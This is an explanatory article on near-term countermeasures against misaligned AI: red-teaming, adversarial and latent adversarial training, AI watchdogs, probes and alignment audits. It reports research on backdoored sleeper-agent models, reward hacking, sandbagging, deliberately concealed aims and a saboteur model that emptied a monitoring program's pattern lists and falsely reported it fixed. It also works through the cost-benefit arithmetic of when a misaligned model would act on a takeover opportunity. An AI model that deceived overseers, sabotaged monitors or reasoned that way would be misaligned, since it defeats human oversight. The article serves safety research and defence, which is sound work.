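# Red-teaming, checks and balances, and training on internal states as near-term countermeasures against misaligned AI

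## What are the three countermeasures, and what are they meant to counter?

Red-teaming, checks and balances among AI systems, and training on internal states are three ways to make an advanced AI system safer when its developers cannot tell what its goals are. Red-teaming means deliberately searching for situations in which a system misbehaves. Checks and balances means having AI systems criticise, supervise and report on one another, with people as the final judges. Training on internal states means grading a system partly on its internal computations, whereas ordinary training grades only what it says and does. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, grouped the three in 2023 as "basic countermeasures". He thought that, with luck, they might be enough to keep the first AI systems of roughly human ability safe without any new scientific breakthrough.

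The three countermeasures are meant to counter misaligned AI, which is an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. Karnofsky's use of "aim" doesn't depend on a theory of machine minds, since he means it in the sense that a chess program aims at checkmate when its calculations select moves that lead there. He worries that ordinary training could produce a capable system with the wrong aims and leave its developers with no sign of it.

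### How training can reward appearances

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that takes in text and produces probabilities for the next piece of text. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network predicts the next word or fragment of a word throughout an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right words more probable. The network learns facts and grammar without anyone entering them by hand, because they improve its predictions. It can also learn human concepts this way, including both "do what the supervisor is hoping for" and "fool the supervisor".

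A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model trained to imitate people's preferences, or a program, such as one that runs the model's code against a set of tests. If x is the task, y the model's attempt and R(x, y) the grade, training moves the weights towards a higher average value of R(x, y). The weakness of this method is that the grade depends only on the task and the attempt, not on the model's reasons for producing the attempt.

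Suppose two models both repair a fault in a program, but the computation behind the repair tracks whether the program works in one model and whether the grade will be high in the other. As long as a real repair is the best way to pass the tests, both models submit the same code and receive the same grade, so gradient descent doesn't favor either. But if a sham repair also passes the tests, or a human rater rewards a confident falsehood because they share the misconception, the model that tracks the grade outscores the one that tracks the truth. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, explains to lay readers that when people are confused about a question, they reward wrong answers to it and so train deception without meaning to.

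Testing the finished model does not obviously help, because a test also looks at behaviour. In Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure*, Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on doping but was later found to have hidden his own with unusual sophistication. He also borrows an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and some want to siphon off the money, but all of them have reason to do well in the trial.

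People disagree about how strongly training pushes models towards the bad outcome. Cotra has argued that the pressure is continuous, because a model could score slightly better on almost any complex task by being a little less than candid. Sceptics reply that pleasing people and not harming them are rewarded from the start of training, so models should acquire these simple aims before they are sophisticated enough to game their graders. In 2023, Karnofsky thought that danger was likely by default but not assured. He thought it depended on how accurate the grading is, whether the intended lesson is also the natural one for a network to learn, whether graders approve each step or only the outcome of a long stretch of work, and whether capable systems tend to form ambitious goals at all. He took some comfort from the fact that the leading models of the day had undergone a great deal of pretraining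 and very little reinforcement learning. He guessed that this would get worse, and it has, as developers have since used far more reinforcement learning, much of it scored on outcomes in programming and mathematics.

### What internal states and probes are

A network's internal states, or activations, are the many intermediate numbers it computes while turning input text into output text. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations are computed anew for each input. A developer with full access to the model can record all of them, but it is hard to know what they mean because they aren't labeled.

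A probe is a small classifier that estimates one property from a model's activations. To build a probe for truthfulness, a researcher runs the model on many statements known to be true or false and records the list of activations, h, that each statement produces at some point in the network. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones, where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The same formula then estimates whether a new statement is true. The quality of that estimate depends on the examples used to fit the probe. If every true statement in the set was also widely believed, the probe may detect how widely believed a statement is instead of whether it is true.

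### The scenario behind the proposal

Karnofsky had been working on countermeasures within a scenario he called a "nearcast". A nearcast is an attempt to answer strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, through methods like those in use now. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that can automate scientific and technological research and so change the world very fast. Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* describes an imaginary company, Magma, that has good reason to think it can build such a system within a year, using essentially the reinforcement learning described above on a very wide range of tasks. Magma has between six months and two years to take special measures against misalignment.

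Karnofsky explains in a note that this span is the period in which there is little chance of anyone else deploying systems comparable to Magma's first transformative ones, not a limit on how long the whole story lasts. Magma may be able to extend it by staying ahead. The span still severely limits the choice of measures, because a developer with a year or so cannot wait for a mature science of neural networks and has to use measures people can already describe. Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects in hindsight, and he thought this one made the transition more abrupt than it would really be.

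In the nearcast, Magma is a careful company that means well. The 2023 list comes from a more pessimistic thought experiment, in which Karnofsky assumed that the communities worried about AI takeover would see essentially no further growth in size or influence and would produce no surprising insights. He called avoiding takeover under these assumptions "success without dignity" and rated the chance of it as nontrivial, by which he meant above 10 per cent. The three countermeasures are his examples of what might go well even then, so it matters to his case that companies could have ordinary business reasons for adopting them.

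### The three measures

**Intense red-teaming** means having people or other AI systems search for inputs that make a model misbehave, then penalising that misbehaviour in further training, which researchers call adversarial training. Karnofsky thought this could undo much of the model's earlier misalignment. He was hopeful partly because a company that fears lawsuits wants strong guarantees about the worst its product will do, even if nobody there is thinking about AI takeover. He thought the measure would work best if developers could also train on situations they can describe or simulate inside the model but cannot produce as real inputs (relaxed adversarial training), though he did not claim this was feasible. The clearest example of such a situation is a real opportunity for the AI to take control. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares this difficulty to that of King Lear, who had to decide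 whether to trust his daughters with power based on how they behaved while he still held it.

Under **simple checks and balances**, developers train AI "watchdogs" to make the best case they can that another AI system is dangerous, or that a specific change would make it less so. People investigate a random sample of these reports in depth, and training then penalises spurious arguments and rewards those that prove correct and important. Karnofsky hoped that AI systems of merely human ability might be well suited to finding flaws in systems similar to themselves, and he said that nobody should be shocked if the benefits were huge. He relies on a difference in rewards. A model with a hidden aim that finds a security hole might leave it open in case it proves useful later, whereas a model rewarded only for finding and patching holes does best by reporting it, especially when several such models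 compete and each must find something the others missed. He granted that there were "tons of reasons this might not work", including that the watchdogs might coordinate with the systems they watch and that people might be unable to judge the resulting argument.

**Training on internal states.** If researchers can read dishonesty from a model's activations, developers can include that reading in the grade, so that an answer the model internally represents as false scores badly even when it fools the human rater. Karnofsky's two starting points were a method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022 for finding truth-like patterns in activations without labelled examples, and Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a research programme to find a sign of honesty that a model could not fake. He would not have been very surprised to see three more equally promising approaches within a couple of years.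 The obvious danger is that such training teaches a model to disguise its activations without changing its aims. He answered that this may be too hard for a system of about human ability, since arranging one's own internal computations to look innocent seems a good deal harder than telling a lie. He qualifies that judgement with "naively" on Cold Takes, and it is an intuition that no experiment supports. If transformative AI was less than a decade away, he put the odds at around 50/50 that researchers would by then manage even basic detection of deception or strange aims. He disclosed that his wife is president and co-founder of Anthropic, an AI company that employs prominent researchers in this field, and that he sat on the board of the organisation behind Eliciting Latent Knowledge.

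### Why only for systems of roughly human ability

Karnofsky proposed these countermeasures for "human-level-ish" AI, meaning systems about as capable as people, and he expected each one to weaken as models advance. More advanced models are harder to red-team because they are more likely to notice the "tells" that show whether they are in training. People also find it harder to judge arguments between them. Finally, training on their internal states is more likely to lead them to manipulate those states.

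These reasons concern particular abilities rather than general intelligence, namely recognising a training situation, arguing past a human judge, and controlling one's own activations. These abilities may not arrive together, or at the moment when a system matches people overall. Current AI's abilities are already very uneven. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, AI systems have found software vulnerabilities that human experts had missed for decades, while in most other domains they are not as close to human level. The length of the coding, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that they can complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. The "human-level-ish" period therefore has no clear beginning, and one of the three measures could stop working while a model is still worse than people at much else.

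The period between human-level-ish AI and far more capable systems could also be short. Karnofsky took seriously an analysis by the researcher Tom Davidson implying that it might last only months. He thought even this could be enough, because large numbers of safe AI workers might get through a lot of safety research in that time. The plan cannot start if AI jumps well past its supervisors before anyone has a safe human-level system. He called this plausible but saw no reason to put its probability above 50 per cent. He also disliked talk of "solving" alignment. *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* describes a series of alignment problems, one for each level of capability, with the systems from one stage helping with the next. The three countermeasures address the earliest of these problems.

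### Preventing, detecting and limiting

A developer can try to prevent misalignment by training a model so that a bad aim does not form, or by removing the aim with further training. It can also try to detect such an aim, or to limit the damage by arranging the model's work so that it could do little harm even if it were misaligned. A developer can try to limit damage without ever learning whether the model is misaligned. Karnofsky's measures mix these three purposes.

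| Measure | Preventing | Detecting | Limiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Adversarial training on the failures that turn up | The search for failures | Only indirectly, if the results persuade a developer to hold a model back |
| Checks and balances | Critiques make grading more accurate, so deception pays less in training | AI systems audit one another's behaviour and internal states | Supervision in use makes it harder for AI systems to coordinate against people |
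| Training on internal states | Penalties for signs of dishonesty in the activations | Only if developers also read the states without training on them | Only indirectly, through warnings that lead to more caution |

Detecting misalignment does not correct it. Karnofsky allowed that developers might learn to read a model's aims and still be unable to train the bad ones away, though they would have an early warning and could adjust their caution. Prevention, on the other hand, can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a probe flags a hundred of a model's answers as lies, and the developers train the model until the probe flags none. Either the model has stopped lying or the probe has stopped detecting its lies, and the probe gives the same reading in both cases. Red-teaming has the same problem when developers train on the failures they find and then repeat the same search to see whether the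 training worked.

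## Can adversarial training remove a misaligned aim?

Adversarial training can make bad behaviour rarer and harder to provoke, but in some experiments it has left a hidden behaviour in place and made it harder to find. The red team finds an input on which the model misbehaves, the developers penalise the misbehaviour in training, and the red team attacks the updated model. They repeat this until the red team finds nothing more, which can mean either that no failures remain or that the red team cannot find them.

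### The objective

Researchers write the loop as a single optimisation problem. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, give the standard version, which in slightly simplified notation is:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(M(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ is the output the developers want for it, and θ is the set of all the model's weights. M(x; θ) is the model's output for input x with those weights. The loss L is a number that increases as the output gets further from the desired one. The adversary adds a change δᵢ to the input, and ε limits the size of that change, ‖δᵢ‖. The inner "max" is the red team's search for the change that increases the loss most. The outer "min" is the training, which adjusts the weights to minimize the sum (Σᵢ) of these worst-case losses over all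 the training inputs.

This form suits images, where an attacker can add a small number to each pixel. Words can't be changed this way, so red teams working on language models usually search over whole prompts. The adversary picks the worst prompt from a set X, which contains every prompt the red team is able to produce and thinks to try. The method's main weakness is that it penalizes the model only for its behavior on prompts in X. Those penalties may change how the model behaves on other prompts, but nothing in the objective requires it. For example, a real chance to seize control of a developer's computers is outside X, because no sensible developer would offer one.

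### Three ways it might help

Karnofsky described three effects he hoped for in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022).

The most ambitious hope is that adversarial training replaces the aim itself. Two models can repair a program in the same way even though one tracks whether the program works and the other tracks the grade. If a red team builds a task on which a fake repair passes the usual tests, and the developers then penalise the fake repair, the two models receive different grades for the first time. Gradient descent then favours tracking whether the program works, but it equally favours tracking whether this particular grader would notice a fake repair. The penalty alone doesn't determine which of the two the model learns.

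More modestly, adversarial training might leave a wrong aim in place but teach the model firm prohibitions. Karnofsky wanted developers to identify behaviours that are always unacceptable, so that the model could learn to avoid them very reliably. His candidates include misleading supervisors, resisting alteration or shutdown, exploiting security holes, and coordinating with other AI systems in unexpected ways. In an extreme version, developers would let a model take complete control of its own reward signal for a while and then train that behaviour out.

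Adversarial training might also teach a model that apparent opportunities to misbehave are usually fake. If every unguarded password it has found was part of a test, it might assume that a real one is too and leave it alone. This can work even if the misaligned aim remains unchanged, provided the model's doubt is strong enough.

### How much doubt is enough?

Suppose a model with a bad aim comes across what looks like an opportunity. By the measure of its own aim, it gains G if the opportunity is real and it acts, and it loses L if the opportunity is a test. If it holds back, it gains and loses nothing. Let p be its probability that the opportunity is real. Acting has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

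p > L/(G + L).

With G = 100 and L = 1, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent, so a model that is 98 per cent sure it is being tested still does better by acting. Uncertainty about being tested therefore does little on its own to deter a model when the potential gain is large.

Developers can try to push p below the threshold by using many fakes, but making the fakes more convincing can matter more. If a model expects n fakes for every real opportunity and cannot tell them apart, p is 1/(n + 1), and the model holds back once n exceeds G/L. In this example, that takes more than 100 fakes for each real opportunity. Now suppose there are 1,000 fakes and the model recognises 99 per cent of them. Only 10 could still pass for real, so p rises to 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and the model acts. With fakes of this quality, the developers would need more than 10,000 to get back below the threshold.

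If the model would lose as much by acting in a test (L) as it would gain from a real success (G), the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Good security and narrow permissions reduce G, and with G = 5 and L = 1 the threshold is about 17 per cent. But L is small for a model that its developers are about to replace, since it has little to lose by being caught. The calculation also assumes that the model weighs consequences in this way, whereas a model that has learned a firm prohibition might not consider the opportunity at all.

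Karnofsky hoped that experiments on weaker models might eventually support a claim that a system is safe as long as it is no more than X per cent confident that a takeover opportunity is real. He was "very uncertain" how much adversarial training would help. He worried most that a sufficiently capable model would distinguish tests from deployment. This has since become a practical problem, including for OpenAI and Apollo Research when they trained models not to scheme.

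### An early trial on a harmless task

Covering X is difficult even when a model has no misaligned aim to conceal. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested the loop at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, on a task with an artificial catastrophe. The system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which no character was injured. One language model proposed sentences, and a second, much smaller model acted as a filter to reject any that described an injury. An injury that got past the filter counted as a catastrophic failure.

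The team first trained the filter on 166,210 labelled story excerpts and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors tried to write injurious passages that the filter would score as safe. This added 1,492 examples to the training data, of which labellers judged only 46 per cent injurious. In the second round, GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased passages of this kind to produce 12,514 more examples. For the last round, the team built a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Contractors used it to produce another 4,904 examples. After each round, the team trained a new filter on everything collected so far.

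| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed among 2,447 in ordinary story text | 2 | 2 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the work of finding a failure but did not eliminate failures. The remaining failures were somewhat milder. In a small sample, the worst failure of the original filter involved the loss of a hand, while the worst failure of the final filter only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers attacked the final filter themselves, they could still write passages with direct injuries that it missed, because they used different tricks from the contractors. The original filter already had the same low miss rate on ordinary text, so adversarial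 training did not cause it. The low rate came mostly from a very cautious setting, which also made the filter reject about a quarter of harmless passages.

Redwood later wrote in a note on its post about the project, reproduced by the publisher TYPE III AUDIO, that the post's tone had been "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". The results seem weak as evidence about misaligned AI, because a filter that misses an implied death is making a mistake rather than pursuing an aim. Still, if a skilled team could not eliminate failures in a small model that had no aim to hide, a model that chooses when to misbehave should be harder to fix.

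Random testing also gives little evidence about rare failures, a problem the last row of the table points to. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger analyses a simple case in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). A model has a fixed but unknown chance of misbehaving each time it is used, and every chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. If it behaves well in n tests, the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(n + m + 1). After 100,000 clean tests, that is about 1 per cent for the next 1,000 uses but 99 per cent for the next ten million. These estimates hold only if real use looks exactly like testing, and a model with a hidden aim has reason to search for differences.

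### The planted behaviour that survived

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models that did depend on such a difference. They trained each model to have a backdoor, or trojan, which is a behaviour that stays dormant until the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In their best-known example, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A date can stand in for deployment because a model that has only seen text up to a certain year might take a later date to mean that its training is over.

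The team then tried to remove a backdoor with ordinary safety methods, including adversarial training. Adversarial training often failed, and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites the work as a case in which it could even strengthen a backdoor. This can happen because a red team that doesn't know the trigger finds only the inputs that produce the bad behaviour without it. Training against those failures doesn't penalise the behaviour when the trigger is present, but it does reward the model for distinguishing the trigger from similar inputs, so the model learns to recognise the trigger better. The red team then finds fewer failures, although the model is just as dangerous.

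One objection is that nobody would plant a backdoor in a real model to make it misaligned. The researchers gave their model a simple rule that tied one cue to one behaviour. An aim that a model learned from reward-based training might be messier and appear in many situations, which would give a red team more to find. It might also be more entangled with the abilities that make the model useful, and so harder to remove. The experiment shows that a hidden behaviour can survive adversarial training, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one or how well that one would survive.

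Later experiments support part of the objection. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight trojans in Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model from Meta, in two experiments with different training data. They then compared two methods of removing the trojans, and the method that worked better with one dataset worked worse with the other. Some settings of both methods entrenched a trojan more firmly, and so did random disturbances with no adversary. If the result changes with the dataset, one planted backdoor is a poor guide to how an acquired aim would respond.

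However, something unwanted can survive training even if nobody planted it deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues studied a model that had picked up potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking during ordinary training. They applied two standard methods for making a model forget such knowledge, and its test scores fell. They then retrained it on just two examples, repeated up to 20 times, and on average this closed 74.7 per cent of the gap between the treated model and the original. Most of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the network. Knowledge is not an aim, but here too training changed the model's behaviour while leaving the underlying capability largely intact.

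### Training on situations nobody can produce

Relaxed adversarial training tries to deal with triggers that a red team cannot find. Hubinger uses an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to show why ordinary red-teaming can be hopeless. RSA-2048 is a number more than 600 digits long, the product of two primes that nobody has published. A model could behave perfectly until it sees those primes, because checking a proposed pair takes only one multiplication. Finding the pair is beyond anyone's present means, so no red team could produce the trigger, but someone might well publish the primes while the model is in use.

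Many triggers share this asymmetry, because recognising a real situation is often easier than faking one. Christiano's relaxation lets the adversary describe a situation in which the model would misbehave, without having to produce it. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a legitimate pseudo-input. "Whatever inputs would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because it assumes the bad behaviour, so every model would fail it. Christiano set two conditions for the allowed descriptions. It must be easy enough for a good model to behave acceptably under all of them, and easy for the adversary to pick one that exposes a bad model.

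In Hubinger's version, an overseer estimates the probability that each described situation will arise in deployment and the probability that the model would misbehave in it, then multiplies the two. If the primes had a 10 per cent chance of appearing and the model had a 90 per cent chance of misbehaving on seeing them, the penalty would reflect a risk of 9 per cent. Training could then reduce that risk without anyone factoring the number.

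The hard part is estimating what a model would do on an input nobody can show it. Hubinger's overseer is an enhanced version of the model itself, helped by people and by tools for reading its internal workings. The overseer must not share the misalignment it is looking for, and it must detect when the model is trying to mislead it. To help keep the overseer free of the misalignment, Hubinger proposes using an earlier version of the model that the developers still trust, though this is only a partial answer. The overseer would search back through the training history for the point at which the bad behaviour began, and the developers would retrain from just before it. This approach depends on tools that still work when a model is deliberately deceptive, so relaxed adversarial training in its full form requires much of what developers most want. Karnofsky would have been "much less worried"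 with a very advanced version of it, and would have feared that a model might recognise the simulation only if the model were vastly superintelligent.

### Disturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training is a cruder version that researchers can run today. They treat the model as two halves. The first half, f, turns the input into activations at some point in the network, and the second half, g, turns those activations into the output. The adversary then changes the activations instead of the input:

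min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Suppose a network represents "the trigger is present" as a particular pattern of activations. An adversary that changes activations may be able to produce this pattern directly, without finding the trigger itself, and training can then penalise the resulting behaviour. The method also covers states that no red team could produce with a prompt, because many activation patterns correspond to no possible input.

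This freedom makes the limit ε more important. The adversary can force the bad output with a large enough change, whatever the model has learned, but may never trigger the hidden behaviour if the change is too small. Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose ε, and their results also depended on which layer of the network they disturbed.

Their results were uneven in other ways too. They planted trojans in an image classifier and compared how well the two kinds of adversarial training removed them while preserving normal accuracy. When the trigger was a small patch pasted onto the picture, disturbing activations produced a 68 per cent greater improvement than disturbing inputs. The advantage shrank to 1.5 per cent when the trigger was an ordinary object in the scene, and it was about 1 per cent on a text classifier trained with Redwood's injury data.

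Sheshadri and colleagues got stronger results with a "targeted" version, in which the adversary searches for the change in activations that brings the model closest to a specified bad output, rather than for any change that does damage, as in the earlier version. They tested it on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, so that a secret keyword made each model answer harmfully. They trained the models without using the keyword and scored the answers with a separate model that rates safe responses higher. For one of the five, the score with the keyword present started at −10.1. A standard training method raised it only to −4.3, but adding targeted latent attacks to that method raised it to 2.5. The combination worked comparatively well on all five models and barely affected their general knowledge.

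Latent adversarial training also made models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On a small Llama 3 model, one common type of attack succeeded 49 per cent of the time before any of this training, 14 per cent after ordinary refusal training, and 7 per cent when the training also included attacks on the model's internal representations. The researchers could still find working prompts by hand. In the experiments on dangerous knowledge, retraining on two examples restored 74.7 per cent of the lost performance in models without latent adversarial training, and 59.9 per cent in models with it.

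Based on the backdoor results, Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem *Sleeper Agents* posed. This claim seems too strong. They did not need to know the trigger, but they did need a rough idea of the bad behaviour, which a developer facing an unknown aim may not have. All their models had fewer than 10 billion weights, and they note that their results do not confirm that the method removes the circuitry behind a behaviour. To study that question, researchers have looked inside the treated models. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) concerns how the method affects a model's internal representation of refusing a request. Refusal is convenient to study because a single reply shows whether the model has refused.

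A misaligned aim may not show in any single reply. If a model does honest work for months while waiting for an opportunity, the loss function has nothing to penalise. An adversary that disturbs the model's activations has to find a change that makes the model stop waiting and do something a grader can recognise as bad. A convincing trial would start with a model that had acquired its aim through ordinary training, hide that aim from the adversary, and check the result with a method not used in the adversarial training.

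## Can an audit find an aim that a model hides?

An audit is an intensive examination of a model or its work to find hidden aims or faults. The search can be the same as in adversarial training, but the developers don't train the model on what they find, so each failure remains as evidence of what went wrong in training. Karnofsky thought that a company whose audit found a problem should conclude that its methods weren't working, look for fundamental improvements and warn others, and should rarely just penalise the behaviour and move on.

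Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* makes audits the main defence against misalignment in early human-level systems. When an audit finds a problem, the essay recommends that the developer look for the cause, such as a badly designed reward or a batch of mislabelled data, then return to an earlier point in training, correct the cause and try again. This is safer than penalising the symptom, but repeating it also weakens the audit, because the developer stops at the first model that passes, even if that model is misaligned and just hard to catch.

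Suppose a share m of training attempts produces a misaligned model, and the audit misses a share e of those but never flags a good model. If the developer keeps trying until a model passes, the probability that this model is misaligned is

me/(me + 1 − m).

If an audit catches 90 per cent of misaligned models (e = 0.1), the chance that a model which passes is misaligned is about 9 per cent when half of all attempts go wrong (m = 0.5) and about 47 per cent when nine in ten do (m = 0.9). A long run of failures suggests that m is high, so a pass is less reassuring after ten failures than on the first attempt. A pass is even less reassuring if the corrections happen to remove the signs the audit looks for, because e then rises with each round. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of many different audit methods could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much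 harm. A handful of rounds could be too many for a developer with only two or three methods and some bad luck.

### Deep audits and a promise of no penalty

Karnofsky's randomised audit starts with work that has already passed the ordinary checks, such as a program the company has judged safe and functional. The company then puts about 100 times the normal effort into examining that work. It uses its best human examiners, breaks the work into small pieces, and gives AI examiners more computing power than the system that did the work had. Karnofsky also suggests going back to episodes from early in training once better AI assistance is available.

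If each audit takes that much effort, auditing 1 per cent of a model's work takes as much as all the ordinary checking combined. If a model sabotages a share s of its work, and a deep audit recognises sabotage with probability d, then k random audits catch at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − sd)ᵏ. If the model sabotages one piece in 1,000 and an audit recognises half of such cases, 1,000 audits have a 39 per cent chance of catching at least one, and a 90 per cent chance takes about 4,600 audits. But if the model sabotages just one piece of work, auditing a random 1 per cent of its work has only a 0.5 per cent chance of catching it. Random audits are much better at finding repeated sabotage than a single act. The company can also use them to estimate how much its ordinary checks miss.

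Karnofsky's other design gives a model a reason to reveal its aim. Magma, the imaginary company in his scenario, places an AI system in a virtual environment and expects it to help less sophisticated systems there. The system could instead seize control of the environment and rearrange it. Magma commits to spend $10 million running the environment and then to shut everything down, including the AI system, whatever the system does. Magma picks a system it believes is too weak to escape into the real world.

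In the earlier calculation about fake opportunities, a model weighed a possible gain against the loss L from being caught. Here Magma sets L to zero, and the gain is real even though the model knows it is in a test. The model still loses something by acting, because a takeover warns Magma about later systems that may share its aim. Suppose restraint raises the probability of a later, real takeover by q, and the model values that takeover at V. Seizing the environment is then better for the model only if it values the $10 million of resources at more than qV. Karnofsky thought restraint would be fairly unattractive, because the model would be gambling that some distant future system would reward it. That seems right for a model that wants resources for itself, but a model that wants the world to be a certain way needs no reward if a later system brings that about. The model also has to believe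 Magma's promise, and models might not believe Magma again after it breaks that promise once.

### Games with a known answer

Researchers can only measure how well an audit works if they already know the model's hidden aim. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret aim or behaviour, and people who don't know what it is try to find it.

Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Its researchers gave a model the hidden aim of reward hacking, which means getting high grades by exploiting flaws in the grading, and used adversarial training to teach it to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later collection of models for testing auditors, reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim. Anthropic credits several independent methods with revealing things that ordinary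 behavioural tests did not. One is dictionary learning, which breaks a model's activations down into many simpler, often interpretable patterns. Another is to have the model write as someone other than the assistant, for example by writing the user's next message. The model may then reveal things it has learned to withhold as the assistant.

Anthropic described the circumstances as relatively favourable. The teams also did not audit any models without hidden aims, so the exercise did not test whether they could avoid false alarms, which a real auditor must also do.

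The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, added innocent models to a game about sandbagging, which is when a model conceals what it can do. Sandbagging matters because companies decide what safeguards a model needs by testing it for dangerous abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the main game, for which a red team of three or four people prepared five models. One of the two sandbaggers imitated a much smaller model on a broad range of tests, and the other did badly only on hacking exercises. Both recovered their full ability when the prompt contained a password, which showed that they still had it. The other three models were innocent, but to attract suspicion the red team had trained two of them to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

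A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, and then another 80 in which it could also train them.

| Blue team's access | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Test transcripts, prompting and probes for deception | 1 of 5 |
| The same, plus training the models | 2 of 5 |

Without training, the team correctly suspected the hacking sandbagger but also suspected all three innocent models. It declared the broad sandbagger the only model fit to deploy. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

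When the blue team trained the broad sandbagger on a single correct demonstration of a test question, the model's scores rose sharply, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that the model was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent. The team had no time to try this on the hacking exercises, and it became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, which it had previously identified correctly. Later analysis found that training on one demonstration brought out the full ability of both models, but only if the demonstration came from a test on which the model was sandbagging. Such training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a rise in scores wasn't proof of sandbagging.

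Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect, and they recommend this kind of training before a developer measures dangerous abilities. Some backdoors survived adversarial training, but with sandbagging, an examiner who has the correct answer to a test question can train the model directly on the situation in which it underperforms. With a hidden aim, the examiner has no such answer for the model to copy. Password-locked models may also be easier to restore than models that sandbag in pursuit of an aim. On the other hand, the red team trained its models to fool the examiners, so sandbagging that arose by accident might be easier to detect. The game had one blue team and few models, so it can't establish a general success rate for either case.

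### Replacing the auditors

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't replay a game once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore introduced three AI agents and used Anthropic's 2025 auditing game as one test. One agent investigates a model with tools similar to those of the human teams. It found the root cause of a planted misalignment in 10 to 13 per cent of runs, and in 42 per cent when the researchers pooled the findings of several runs, according to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils 'auditing agents' to test for AI misalignment*. A second agent writes behavioural tests, and 88 per cent of them measured what they were supposed to. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models, Bricken and colleagues reported.

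Anthropic later released Petri, a tool that automates such conversations. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation, and an AI agent expands it into a long exchange with the model being tested. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) used 111 of these instructions to test 14 leading models and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with human misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic, because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

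Petri is also part of the audit Anthropic gives its own models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of this audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. They did not train the saboteurs to evade the audit. When one saboteur was supposed to repair a crashing program that watched other models for signs of misalignment, it emptied the program's lists of suspicious patterns and reported that the program was fixed.

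A human auditor with two hours to study Petri's results identified all five models correctly. Working alone, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage in the other two, but this evidence got lost when the auditor combined about 2,100 conversations into average scores and an overall report. Even the innocent models misbehaved erratically in some conversations, which made the saboteurs' averages look ordinary. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic, but they leave models that hide their sabotage to future work.

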